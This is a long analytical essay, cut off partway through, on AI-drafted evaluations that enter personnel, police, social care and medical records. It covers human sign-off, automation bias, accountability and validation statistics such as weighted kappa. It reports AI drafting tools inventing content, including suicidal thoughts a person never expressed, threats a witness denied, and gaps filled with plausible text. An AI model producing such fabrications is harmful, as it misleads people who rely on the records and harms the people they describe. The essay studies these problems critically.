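# AI-Written Evaluations of People in Permanent Records: Validity, Bias, Drift and Human Sign-Off

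## How AI-written judgments enter people's permanent records

An AI-drafted evaluation is a judgment of a person or their work whose first wording or rating came from an AI system. Managers now use such drafts for performance reviews, teachers for marking and report comments, social workers for assessments, doctors for clinical notes and police officers for incident reports. A human signer approves the text and puts their name to it. The institution then keeps it in a permanent record, which is a file that later readers will use, such as a personnel file, school or care record, medical history or police file.

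Institutions have long held the person who signs an evaluation accountable for it, and they could usually assume that the signer had also formed the judgments in it. When software writes the first draft, sign-off can mean anything from rewriting the draft closely to approving it with a click. People disagree about whether the signature still makes anyone accountable or only appears to. Some of the best tools for settling this question come from educational measurement, the field that studies when test scores can be trusted, because testing organisations have scored essays by computer since the 1990s.

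### One review, from notes to file

Suppose a manager has to write an analyst's yearly review from a page of notes. Two of the analyst's four quarterly reports were late, one because another team sent its figures late. A client praised her slides. She said little in planning meetings and twice asked for a written brief before starting a task. The analyst is invented, but the steps that follow come from current software and employers' instructions to managers.

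The notes are only part of the source material. HRD's *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for* describes a growing number of platforms that draft review summaries from chat messages, project trackers and goal systems. *Prepare and write your reviews with the Review Agent*, a help page from the vendor Workleap, lists what its tool can use: goals, agendas of one-to-one meetings, messages of recognition from colleagues, past reviews and, if the manager connects them, email, calendars and Slack. Because the tool can use past reviews, last year's opinion of the analyst can become evidence for this year's. The sources also depend on who is writing the review. A manager's draft can draw on the one-to-one meetings, while a colleague reviewing the same analyst gets a draft based only on their shared work.

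The manager next writes a prompt for the AI. The farm trade association Western Growers warns its members that a bare request such as "write an evaluation for Alex" may produce generic stereotypes, exaggerated strengths or a harsher tone than the manager intended. A fuller prompt supplies facts and determines how the evaluation presents them. The University of Michigan's *Performance Evaluations* suggests that supervisors have AI sort feedback into strengths, impact, development areas and next steps. UNC Charlotte's *How Managers Can Use AI to Support Employee Appraisals* includes "reframing challenges or obstacles into constructive development feedback" among its uses for AI. The manager in the example pastes in the notes and asks for a balanced paragraph under each heading.

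The software's draft lists "produces polished client material" under the analyst's strengths and "would benefit from showing more initiative" under her development areas. The word "initiative" does not appear in the notes. The software inferred it, presumably from the quiet meetings and the two requests for a brief, but another reader might have taken the requests as a sign of care. Good tools have some protection against invention. When evidence is thin, Workleap's tool writes a short answer and flags it. It also lets the manager choose between a full draft, one suggestion at a time, or no help unless asked. But the notes on this analyst are inconclusive about what she is like rather than thin.

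The manager edits the draft, changing "polished" to "excellent", adding the client's name, and keeping the sentence about initiative because it sounds about right. Readers of the finished text can't tell which sentences the manager considered and kept and which the manager never noticed. The manager then selects the rating "partly meets expectations" and submits the evaluation.

A second person may then sign the review. At the University of Virginia, a submitted review goes to the manager's manager, who can approve it or send it back but cannot edit anyone's entries. This second signer sees the ratings, comments and any supporting documents, but may never have worked with the analyst. In Workleap's system, the reviewer can reopen a review and change the paragraph until the organisation locks the review cycle.

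Other people then begin to use the review. The University of Wisconsin–Madison uses the same step for annual reviews and final probation reviews, in which the manager enters comments and an overall rating. In software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, performance reviews, improvement plans and disciplinary actions all start from the same menu. So two years later, someone deciding whether the analyst keeps her job may read a sentence that the manager kept because it sounded about right.

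Police reports follow much the same sequence. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and writes a report from it. In Aurora, Colorado, the officer typically copies that draft into a word processor, revises it and transfers it to the records system, according to the Denver newspaper Westword. A spokeswoman for the police in nearby Boulder told Westword that each report remains "100 percent the responsibility" of the officer who authors it.

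### Four kinds of statement

The analyst's review mixes statements that need different kinds of support. "Two of four quarterly reports came in after the deadline" is a factual claim that anyone with the delivery dates can check. "Partly meets expectations" is a rating, which means little unless managers apply the scale alike. "Lacks initiative" is a characterisation. It attributes a lasting quality to a person, and no single document could prove it wrong. "Should not lead a project next year" is a recommendation about what the employer should do, usually based on a rating or a characterisation. Ratings and characterisations are evaluative judgments, and most of the dispute over AI drafting concerns them.

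Writing guides encourage managers to state facts. Teamflect's *How to Write Performance Review Comments with AI*, a vendor's leaflet, tells them to replace "you're disorganized" with a statement that the project missed several sections of its scope. Employers' rules are strictest about ratings. UNC Charlotte's *What Not to Do When Using AI for Employee Evaluations* (2026) tells managers not to rely on AI to determine them. Workleap's tool doesn't propose a rating by default, but it can set out what the evidence would support under each plausible rating.

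It is odd to reserve ratings for people but let software write the comments. A middling score means little outside the organisation that gave it, but a comment such as "lacks initiative" can be understood without a scale, and it gives later readers an explanation of the score. Some employers also let AI set ratings. Sweeney (2026) reports in *AI Can Evaluate Staff. Should It?* that at Tailor Brands, a company that helps people start businesses, AI scores every customer-support exchange every day. Managers there typically look at an employee's highest- and lowest-scoring exchanges, so nobody reviews most of the scores in between.

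Sorting sentences into kinds does not catch every judgment, because a summary can imply one without stating it. Suppose the draft had dropped the line about initiative and said only that two reports were late, that the analyst spoke rarely in planning meetings and that she twice asked for a written brief. All of this is true, but most readers would still conclude that she lacks initiative, and they would hold that conclusion more firmly because they had reached it themselves. The draft would create this impression by leaving out the client's praise and the other team's delay. The template adds to the problem, because a box for development areas will be filled in even when nothing from that year belongs there.

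A judgment can also go unnoticed when software turns data into words. People Managing People's *Continuous Performance Feedback Sounds Transformative* describes a manager at a 2,000-person business who approved the phrase "strong communicator" because the data seemed complete. The software had measured communication by meeting attendance, and nobody had told the managers. If the draft had reported the attendance figure itself, the manager could have decided how much weight to give it.

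A police report can argue for a judgment even when every sentence in it describes an event. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites the law professor Andrew Ferguson's description of such a report as facts applied to law, which together show why the police suspect someone. Omissions can also affect the case a report makes. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2026) points out that a company may sell a police force both the drafting software and other surveillance equipment. The company then has an interest in keeping that equipment out of the reports or having it described favorably.

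### What permanence adds

Most of the careless things people say about one another are forgotten, but when a judgment is recorded in a person's file, everyone who later reads the file starts from that judgment.

A judgment in someone's record shapes how later readers see that person. A new manager may read that an analyst lacks initiative before meeting her, and will then notice when she is quiet in meetings and overlook the rest of what she does. In criminal cases, the police report can decide the outcome. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) explains that these reports guide charging decisions and plea negotiations and serve as a baseline for assessing an officer's testimony. Nearly all convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to decide a case.

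Later readers also cannot question the source. The manager may have left, and the page of notes may have been thrown away. A person who wrote the sentence would have had a reason for it and might recall that reason if asked. An AI system asked the same question will generate a new explanation, which is not a record of why it used the word "initiative". Police reports can be easier to check because the footage may survive. Fradella and White recount an Australian case in which a Draft One report said that a person with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the recording, the woman said on it that there had been no threats. The officer found the mistake while trying the tool on an old case with the footage available. Nobody films planning meetings for the personnel file, so a reader who doubts the analyst's review has no recording to check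 it against.

Judgments also spread through copying. Busy people reused existing wording before AI, but drafting software makes reuse a standard step. Workleap's tool reads past reviews as evidence and takes the reviewer's style from them. If next year's draft repeats that the analyst should show more initiative, the file will hold two entries that agree, and a third reader will take them for two observations, though both may come from one guess about two requests for a written brief. Factual errors can spread in the same way, but somebody may eventually check a date, whereas a characterisation contains nothing to look up and seems better founded each time it is repeated.

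### How common the practice is

Estimates of how many managers use AI in evaluations vary considerably between surveys. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, published in October 2026, reports that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by the company Headway said they had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%, but the questions differed enough that the drop may not reflect a real decline. Sweeney cites a 2025 Resume Builder survey in which 91% of managers used AI to assess performance. A gap that wide suggests the surveys counted different groups of managers.

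Personnel departments report less use of AI. In a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources professionals by SHRM, their American association, 39% said their own function had adopted AI. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%, and performance management was not among the top four. Both accounts can be right, because managers can paste notes into a chatbot without anyone's permission. When a large employer builds drafting into its systems, volumes grow quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that staff at the consulting firm Accenture had used its AI "feedback coach" more than three million times in roughly nine months, and that the amount of feedback had risen by 89%.

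The available figures for British social care and medicine cover transcription tools, which turn recorded conversations into notes. CARE, a Christian charity, reports in an undated summary of Ada Lovelace Institute research that 85 local authorities use these tools in social care and 98% of general practitioners have access to one. The summary's figure for general practitioners doesn't show how many use the tools, and a transcript is not yet an assessment. But the notes go into the official record, and one social worker interviewed by the institute described a tool that had wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts.

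In policing, Fradella and White report that hundreds of American departments had Draft One as of 1 December 2026. That is a small minority, since the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* counts more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States, each of which must make its own decision about the technology. But use is spreading. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found a "small but growing number" of departments in that state doing so. In one of them, Warren, officers piloting Draft One had to write as little as a tenth of some narratives themselves, according to Fradella and White. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* describes a San Francisco pilot limited to citations and lower-level cases.

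AI use is hardest to count in schools. A teacher can mark a set of essays or draft thirty report comments with a general-purpose chatbot and leave no trace in any school system, so there are no national figures comparable to those for police or general practice.

### Terms from educational measurement

Researchers who study tests have names for most of what can go wrong in the analyst's review.

A construct is the quality that an evaluation claims to assess, such as initiative, writing ability or job performance. Nobody observes a construct directly, so people treat behaviour as a sign of it. The "strong communicator" software went wrong here because turning up to meetings is a poor sign of communicating well.

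Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the intended reading and use of a score or judgment. The same judgment can therefore be valid for one use but not for another. The manager's notes might justify offering the analyst a course on running meetings but fall far short of justifying her dismissal, even though both decisions could cite the same sentence.

Severity is a rater's consistent tendency to judge lower or higher than some reference, such as the average of several experienced raters. A drafting system can be harsh or lenient, just as a teacher can, but it affects everyone whose manager uses it, while a strict teacher affects only a few classes.

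Halo occurs when one overall impression affects ratings that should be separate. The late reports might lower the analyst's teamwork score, for example, even though they have no bearing on teamwork. Halo can also raise scores, and fluent writers tend to get credit for sound reasoning.

Score drift is a change over time in the standard that a rater or scoring system applies. A teacher may mark the last essay in the pile more harshly than the first. Software's standard can change overnight, when a vendor replaces the model behind the product and the same notes start to produce a less favorable paragraph.

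Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors. It can affect even a signer who reads every line. Rubber-stamping is a separate problem, which is approving drafts without any check that could have changed the outcome. Andrew Whyatt-Sames, an organizational psychologist interviewed by People Managing People, says most managers treat an AI summary as a draft to approve rather than something to question. This attitude makes both problems more likely.

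### Four views of what should govern the drafts

The first view is that AI may help with the writing as long as the person who signs takes responsibility for the substance and final wording, as the University of Michigan tells its supervisors. People who think like test developers reply that a signer cannot make up for an unsound instrument, and that an institution should validate the drafting system, as it would an examination, before anyone relies on it. A third position emphasizes provenance, the traceable origin of each part of a record, and the subject's right to challenge it. EFF, a digital-rights group, similarly argues that Axon's draft and the officer's edited version should count as two records. Others hold that a person must write certain judgments from the start. The ACLU opposes AI drafting of police reports altogether, and the management scholar Tiffany Keller Hansbrough told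 Sweeney that AI should not write comments on anyone's performance because it "didn't see the performance".

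## The view that a responsible signature is enough

People have long signed text they did not write. Ministers sign letters that civil servants drafted, and senior doctors sign notes that their juniors wrote up. The signature still counts because the signer could have changed the text and will have to defend it. People who think a responsible signature is enough see AI drafting as another case of this. The University of Michigan requires its supervisors to check that a draft is accurate, fair and consistent with their unit's practice, and it wants AI to support their judgment without replacing it.

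Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland uses an AI tool called Magic Notes to record conversations and turn them into notes. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work there, calls it a Dictaphone with a typewriter built in. Staff must edit every note before copying it into the council's system, and Morgan insists that they then "own" it. He was speaking in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

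The signer also has information that the software lacks. The analyst's manager knows why one of the two reports was late, and can delete the sentence about initiative in a few seconds without any technical skill. Managers can also use that knowledge before they open the software. In Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), David Walton, a partner at the law firm Fisher Phillips, advises employers to start with something a person wrote and have AI improve it, rather than give AI unsorted notes and ask for a finished review.

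The drafts should also be compared with what they replace. A good evaluation, the University of Michigan observes, takes a lot of time and a solid memory of what happened months ago. Managers who lack either write late, thin reviews that mostly cover the last few weeks. Social workers are short of time too. Morgan's council found that its children and families staff worked nine unpaid hours a week and spent about a third of their time on administration. According to Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, social workers across the profession spend only around 20% of the week face to face with the people they help. Parker helps run the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that has criticised how councils adopted these tools, but still accepts that a carefully used tool may produce records as good as, or better than, an overstretched social worker's own notes.

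AI-drafted evaluations should be compared with the ones tired human authors write, but hardly anyone has done this. Critics tend to judge AI drafts against what a careful person would write with plenty of time. Defenders point to tired authors but rarely compare their records with AI-drafted ones.

The public seems to accept the arrangement, at least in outline. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, told the same webinar about an experiment with carers in England. Each carer read about a social care assessment. In one version the social worker took notes by hand, in another an AI tool summarised the conversation and the social worker checked the summary, and in the third the AI tool summarised it but the text did not mention a check. The carers rated the process much lower on almost every measure when the check was not mentioned. When it was, they rated the AI version above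 handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information to decide fairly, but below them for privacy and for treating someone as a person rather than a case.

### Where employers draw the line

JPMorgan lets its managers use an internal chatbot to help with evaluations. Bloomberg Government reports that the bank's guidelines bar them from using it to assign performance scores or make promotion decisions. UNC Charlotte, which has a similar rule about ratings, also forbids managers from pasting in AI text they haven't reviewed.

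Rules like these still let the software write the comments that later decisions depend on. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer at Ogletree Deakins who represents employers, points out that employers use performance evaluations to decide promotions, bonuses and redundancies, so a flaw in an evaluation affects all of those decisions.

Some rules also make the signer's job harder. UNC Charlotte tells managers to keep their prompts general and leave out confidential details, which protects employees' privacy. But general prompts tend to produce the generic drafts that Western Growers warns its members about. The manager then has to add everything specific to the person, and may not do so with twelve reviews due on Friday.

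Software makers build sign-off into their products, and Axon has gone further than most. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) lists the safeguards that Axon described for Draft One, its police report writer: blanks the officer must fill in, deliberate errors to correct, and a setting for how much of the text the officer must supply. The officer then confirms under oath that the report is accurate. These are serious attempts to make the signature meaningful, but an officer who finds the planted errors may still miss the unintended ones, which matter more.

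Morgan's council adds a first-line manager as a second reader, who checks that each record is personal to the child or family and doesn't look AI-generated. The first check is sensible, but the second could backfire, because removing machine phrasing gives later readers less reason to scrutinize the record.

The typist comparison has a weakness too. A typist takes down what the author dictates, whereas these tools also summarise. Morgan describes Magic Notes producing a list of actions from an hour's supervision meeting. Choosing which points belong on file is part of the judgment. A signer who edits the summary is correcting the software's selection, and has to remember the conversation well enough to notice what was left out.

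### Does drafting free up time for checking?

The signature view assumes that the software saves the signer time by drafting the evaluation, and that the signer spends some of that time reading the draft closely. If the software saves no time, the signer has no extra time for careful checking.

Axon's publicity for Draft One quoted an officer from a department testing it, who said that users spent 82% less time on reports. In 2024, Adams and colleagues tested whether Draft One saves time with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and 43 to write reports as usual. The records system logged when officers opened each report and submitted it for review. Across 755 reports, the officers with Draft One were not significantly faster. A second analysis, covering 6,084 reports over a full year, gave the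 same result.

The trial rules out the 82% cut. Reports in Manchester had been taking about 55 minutes on average, so a cut that large would have saved some 45 minutes each, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a saving of ten. The trial can't rule out a smaller saving, because report times varied greatly and included interruptions, and the planning calculation treated every report as independent even though each officer wrote several. The software has also changed since 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what current versions can do.

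A null result also doesn't show that the officers gained nothing. Their training had repeatedly stressed that they must verify the draft and remove anything that wasn't factual. They may have typed less and checked more, as a defender of signatures would want, but the researchers measured only duration, so we can't tell whether they did.

In a follow-up survey, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, found that 48% of the officers who had used the tool reported saving time. Yet these officers did not differ significantly from the control group in how much they thought AI sped up or improved reports. Supervisors thought the reports were better and more complete, but their impressions are weaker evidence than a comparison with the camera footage, particularly when the software is good at producing text that looks complete.

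So people can feel faster without being faster, which is a reason to treat the figures from social care with caution. Morgan's council reported that its pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average, based on staff reports and its own data. Oliver Bruff, who researched these tools for the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the same webinar that some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some saved nothing because they checked every draft line by line.

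Councils usually count hours saved, which makes that last group, their most careful checkers, look like failures and a worker who skims for two minutes look like a success. The count doesn't show what the skimming missed. Hours saved are useful only alongside a measure of the records' quality, which few councils collect.

The time AI saves can also be filled with other work instead of checking. Morgan refused to use it to increase caseloads, saying staff were already too busy. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that a manager elsewhere wanted to find out whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, told Bloomberg Government that a company that pays for AI review software is probably buying it to reduce its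 managers' work. Such a company seems unlikely to set aside the saved hours for proofreading.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

*Scribe and Prejudice*, the institute's study published in February 2026, gives the fullest account of signing in practice. It draws on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, carried out between spring and autumn 2025. Most were with social workers who used AI transcription tools, and others were with managers who bought or evaluated them.

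The social workers liked the tools, often very much. Professional Social Work reports that one could not imagine doing the job without them and another had stopped turning on the laptop at weekends. Some said they listened better when they weren't taking notes. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation specialising in social care law, says in its summary of the study that neurodivergent and disabled staff could find the tools transformative. Anyone arguing that a responsible signature is not enough has to account for the fact that the people who carry the responsibility are mostly glad to have the software.

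The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* includes the researchers' statement that "social workers assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools." Bruff said that the companies relied on the same principle throughout their interviews and that social workers accepted the duty to check as part of their professional ethics. Their checks varied widely. Some read for a couple of minutes, looked for glaring errors and pasted the text into the council's system, while others spent an hour or more. Bruff found very little agreement about what a meaningful check would involve.

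The social worker whose tool had invented suicidal thoughts caught the sentence before it reached the file, but other mistakes got through. One social worker said colleagues hadn't proofread properly and had left wrong names and somebody's remarks about a cat on a child's file. Bruff said that in another record, talk of the weather or a family's pets crowded out the important point, that the parents' fights were distressing their child.

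Several social workers also found the drafts stiff and academic, and one called the way the tool described children "horrific" and spent a long time correcting it. Wording matters more to an evaluation than a misspelt name does, because a cold or clinical description can change how a later reader sees a child even when every fact in it is right. A signer looking for glaring errors will miss this kind of problem.

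In Bruff's account, nobody interviewed said that errors were slipping through in their own records, but they had seen them in their colleagues' work. It seems likelier that people judge their own checking by the errors they catch, since those are the only ones they know about, than that the institute happened to speak to the careful ones. A signer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the text is right.

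Councils set different rules. Some banned AI transcription for statutory assessments, decisions about mental capacity and the protection of people at risk. Others allowed it for these purposes if the worker reviewed the output and the person had agreed. Only some police forces forbade AI recording at joint meetings with social workers and children. Frontline staff had to sort out the contradictions, often by themselves. American social workers have similar trouble. The Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026), at the University of Texas, worked with the social workers' national association to survey 1,179 of them and found that AI was becoming a routine part of practice while clear guidance on using it ethically remained scarce.

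The study is small and relies on what people chose to tell interviewers, and the researchers did not check finished records against recordings. It therefore can't show how often errors reach a file, or whether they do so more often than in handwritten notes. But it does establish that workers in one profession, under the same duty of accuracy, gave the same approval after checks that ranged from two minutes to more than an hour. A judge or a new social worker who reads the signed record cannot tell which kind of check it received.

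### Blame without control

If the sentence about suicide had stayed in, the social worker would have signed a false statement about a vulnerable person, and the rules would have held that worker responsible. The worker may then have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can end up doing the reverse, absorbing the blame for a failure and so protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

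Elish discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Much of the public account centred on the pilots' mistakes. Elish did not deny the mistakes, but argued that years of automation had left crews with little practice at flying by hand, and that the system had then returned control to them at an especially difficult moment. The pilots were formally in command, but other people's design choices had done much to create the situation.

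A social worker also has only partial command of the draft. Some tools use language models to fill in passages where the audio is poor or silent. In *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE argues that vendors have thereby "integrated a hallucination risk as a design choice". The transcript reads smoothly but contains more fabrication. The social worker did not make that choice and may not know about it. Some tools also delete the audio within 30 days as standard, so by the time a parent disputes a sentence in the family court, the worker may have no recording to check it against.

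Signers cannot see some faults, however carefully they read. Parker's example is a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. Each summary might look reasonable, and only someone comparing hundreds of them would see the pattern. No individual social worker does that, but the vendor or a large employer could.

Defenders of the signature have a good reply, which is that a manager writing a review has far more control than an operator who has to take over a failing machine. The crew of flight 447 had only a few minutes, in the dark and with contradictory instruments, whereas a manager has days and can delete a paragraph and write another. On this view, failing to notice a problem is a poor excuse, because checking the review was the manager's job.

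I have no objection to that reply when the signer really can refuse the draft. In Dumfries and Galloway, the council trained 1,100 staff and left them free to ignore the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. But that freedom shrinks once an employer sets caseloads on the assumption that everyone drafts with AI, because anyone who refuses falls behind. The signer is then still responsible for the text but has lost most of the control over it.

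### Oversight as a licence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms, and concluded from the available research that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool that it could not otherwise justify. This argument is more damaging than Elish's concern about what happens to the signer after a failure.

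Meers's experiment can also be used to support Green's argument, although it seemed to favor signatures. The carers learned only that a social worker had checked the summary, not how long the check took or whether it caught anything, and this still restored their confidence. An agency that wanted public acceptance at the lowest cost would promise a check and spend very little on it.

The way councils bought these tools gives the argument some support. Many councils, short of money and staff, ran brief pilots and sometimes shortened the procurement process. CASCAIDr notes that their evaluations dealt overwhelmingly with efficiency and produced almost no systematic evidence about whether decisions were fair or how people experienced care. A council that believes its social workers will catch the errors has less reason to count them.

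Defenders of signatures can reply to Green in two ways. First, they can say that Green was writing mainly about algorithms that produce a score or a recommendation, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An official can't look inside a risk score and fix it, but anyone who was at a meeting can correct a paragraph about it. This difference is real, though it helps least with characterisations, where there may be no plain fact to restore. Second, they can say that removing the human check would leave people worse off. That is true, but Green doesn't propose removing it. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. A defender of signatures could accept all of these requirements, but would then be giving up the claim that a signature is enough.

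### What the employer and the vendor owe

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, a lawyer signed a court filing that a colleague had researched with ChatGPT. Several of the precedents it cited did not exist. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000, and remarked that there was nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The signature made the lawyer answerable for the filing, as defenders of sign-off say it should. It helped that the other side could look up the precedents, whereas no one can check an evaluation's claim that a person "lacks initiative" in the same way.

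In the second case, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT when drafting a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences. According to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*, the report contained inaccurate information that played down the risks to the child, although it did not change the outcome. In *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, looked beyond the worker's conduct and examined whether the department had taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and protected. OVIC found that it had not and ordered the department to ban and block a range of AI tools.

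The difference comes largely from the law each body was applying. Court rules place duties on the lawyer who signs, while Victoria's privacy law places them on the organisation that holds the information. In Britain, a social worker who files a false AI-drafted sentence could face a professional regulator, which judges individuals. The Ada Lovelace researchers warned of professional or legal repercussions of this kind, but did not report that any of the people they interviewed had suffered them.

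The British Association of Social Workers holds that the social worker using an AI tool is ultimately accountable, and that their liability grows if they use AI on a personal device without their employer's permission, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. The association also urges employers to train their staff, give clear guidance and keep evaluating the tools. However, participants in discussions described in Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* debated whether detailed guidance from a regulator might undercut the principle that social workers answer for themselves.

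Several parties can be at fault for the same error, and blaming one does not excuse the others. Suppose the invented suicidal thoughts in the earlier example had reached the file. A worker who had an hour to check and used two minutes is at fault. If the caseload allowed only two minutes, the employer is at fault as well, and more seriously, since it will have put everyone on the team in the same position. If the software filled a silence with an invented sentence, the vendor sold a product prone to this error and should at least have told its customers.

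Employers' first obligation is to give staff time for review. Parker argues that councils should reserve the hours saved by transcription for this and count those hours when working out whether a tool pays for itself. Employers should also train staff in how these systems go wrong and give them a real option to write the record themselves. The institute asked for guidance on using the tools in statutory work, with accountability extending beyond the individual worker. England now has non-statutory national guidance, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published on 20 November. The government announced it as a way to cut paperwork.

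Vendors should disclose information that only they have, such as how often the tool invents text, when it fills gaps and how it performs with different accents. Little currently compels them to do so. Parker notes that councils have no detailed way to compare the accuracy or bias of different tools. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 healthcare transcription tools are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device, although Bruff described such tools as subject to the medicines regulator.

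Lefley thinks it unrealistic to expect vendors to redesign these tools voluntarily. But so many councils are buying them that they could insist on changes, making error figures and longer storage of audio conditions of the contract. A social worker signing off a record can't negotiate those terms. Police and prosecutors in England and Wales already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe it.

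## The view that the drafting system must be validated like a test

A council that wants to write error figures into its contract has to decide what counts as an error, who will look for errors and how many it will tolerate. Testing organisations have worked on these questions for decades. People in that field treat any system that rates or describes people as a measuring instrument, whoever signs the result. They want evidence that it works for a particular purpose before anyone uses it that way. They don't accept careful reading by the signer as a substitute, because some faults, such as the gender bias in Parker's example, don't show in any single summary.

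The field has sixty years of experience with machine scoring. According to a 2025 report by the testing company LanguageCert on its own scoring system, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade of 1966 used regression to predict human scores from sentence length, word count, punctuation and similar surface features. Anyone who wanted to use such a program had to explain why those features were a valid measure of writing, and much of the later research on automated scoring tries to explain this. The practice is now routine. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), the state's reading and language arts tests produced about 9.7 million written responses that spring, and software alone set the final score for about 72% of them.

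### From what someone did to what happens to them

The measurement theorist Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), treats validity as an argument. Whoever proposes to use a score must first state the inferences that lead from a person's observed performance to a conclusion and a decision, and then give evidence for each. If any inference is doubtful or unstated, the use isn't valid. There are usually four inferences, called scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

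Suppose the analyst in the earlier example gets a review that rates her 2 out of 5 for initiative. The scoring link runs from the manager's notes to that number. Someone has to show that the rating rules give a 2 for quiet meetings and two requests for a brief, and that other raters would apply the rules in the same way.

Generalization is the inference from those two requests for a brief, a very small sample, to all the similar occasions on which she might have been observed. It depends on whether notes from a different quarter, or from a colleague who sat in the same meetings, would lead to the same rating.

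Extrapolation widens the claim again, from initiative in meetings and briefs to initiative at work in general, including the client work the manager never saw. The last link connects that claim to a decision, such as keeping her from leading a project. That link requires evidence that people with low initiative ratings lead projects worse, and that keeping them from the role does more good than harm.

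On this view, the AI's sentence about initiative is flawed because the draft moves from two or three incidents to a general quality without supporting the steps in between. A manager might well make the same unsupported inference, but would have at least one chance to notice it when writing the sentence from scratch.

Some specialists think the word "validity" covers too much here. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that support for what a score means and support for how people use it are separate concerns that need different methods. This distinction helps decide who should provide which evidence. A software company could gather evidence that its drafts describe people accurately, but it can't show that a particular employer is right to dismiss someone because of a draft.

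### Measuring agreement with human raters

Where an AI system produces ratings, the usual first test is to compare them with ratings that people gave to the same work. Testing organisations rely mainly on two statistics. Quadratic weighted kappa measures how closely the two sets of ratings agree, case by case:

QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) ÷ (sum of w × E)

The calculation of kappa covers every possible pair of ratings, such as a 3 from the manager and a 4 from the AI. For each pair, O is the share of cases that received it, and E is the share expected by chance if each rater kept the same overall mix of ratings but assigned them at random. The penalty, w, is the square of the distance between the two ratings, so it is 1 for ratings one point apart, 4 for two points and 9 for three. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

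The standardized mean difference shows whether the AI is more severe or more lenient than people on average:

SMD = (average AI rating − average human rating) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation can come from the human ratings alone or from both sets pooled. A positive result means the AI's ratings are higher on average than the human ratings.

An employer needs both, because a useless system can do well on simpler measures. Suppose managers rate 80% of their staff 3 out of 5, 10% 2 and 10% 4, while the software gives everyone a 3. The software agrees exactly with the managers in 80% of cases, and the two averages are identical, so the standardized mean difference is 0. But its kappa is 0, because it doesn't distinguish between employees. Workplace ratings often bunch in the middle, so a vendor's claim of 80% agreement means very little until the buyer knows how the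 ratings were spread.

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets the best-known limits. Kappa between the AI and human raters should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters, a gap called degradation. The standardized mean difference between AI and human scores should stay within 0.15 in either direction. If kappa is 0.84 between two managers and 0.72 between the AI and the managers, the AI meets the 0.70 minimum but fails the degradation limit because the gap is 0.12.

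In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a report from the American testing organisation ETS, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) confirm that these limits are widely used and explain the 0.70 threshold. A correlation of 0.70 means that the automated scores account for about half of the variation in human scores, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. That standard is modest and not very principled. In *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014) called the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary" and used more lenient bands for their own low-stakes science questions.

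The limits can also fail to detect a bad scoring model. Casabianca and colleagues came across a test question on which the automated scores had a kappa of 0.86 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01, both excellent, but did poorly on a third statistic. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE, compares the AI's scores with the "true score", meaning the average that a response would get if a great many people rated it:

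PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error of the AI's scores) ÷ (variance of the true scores)

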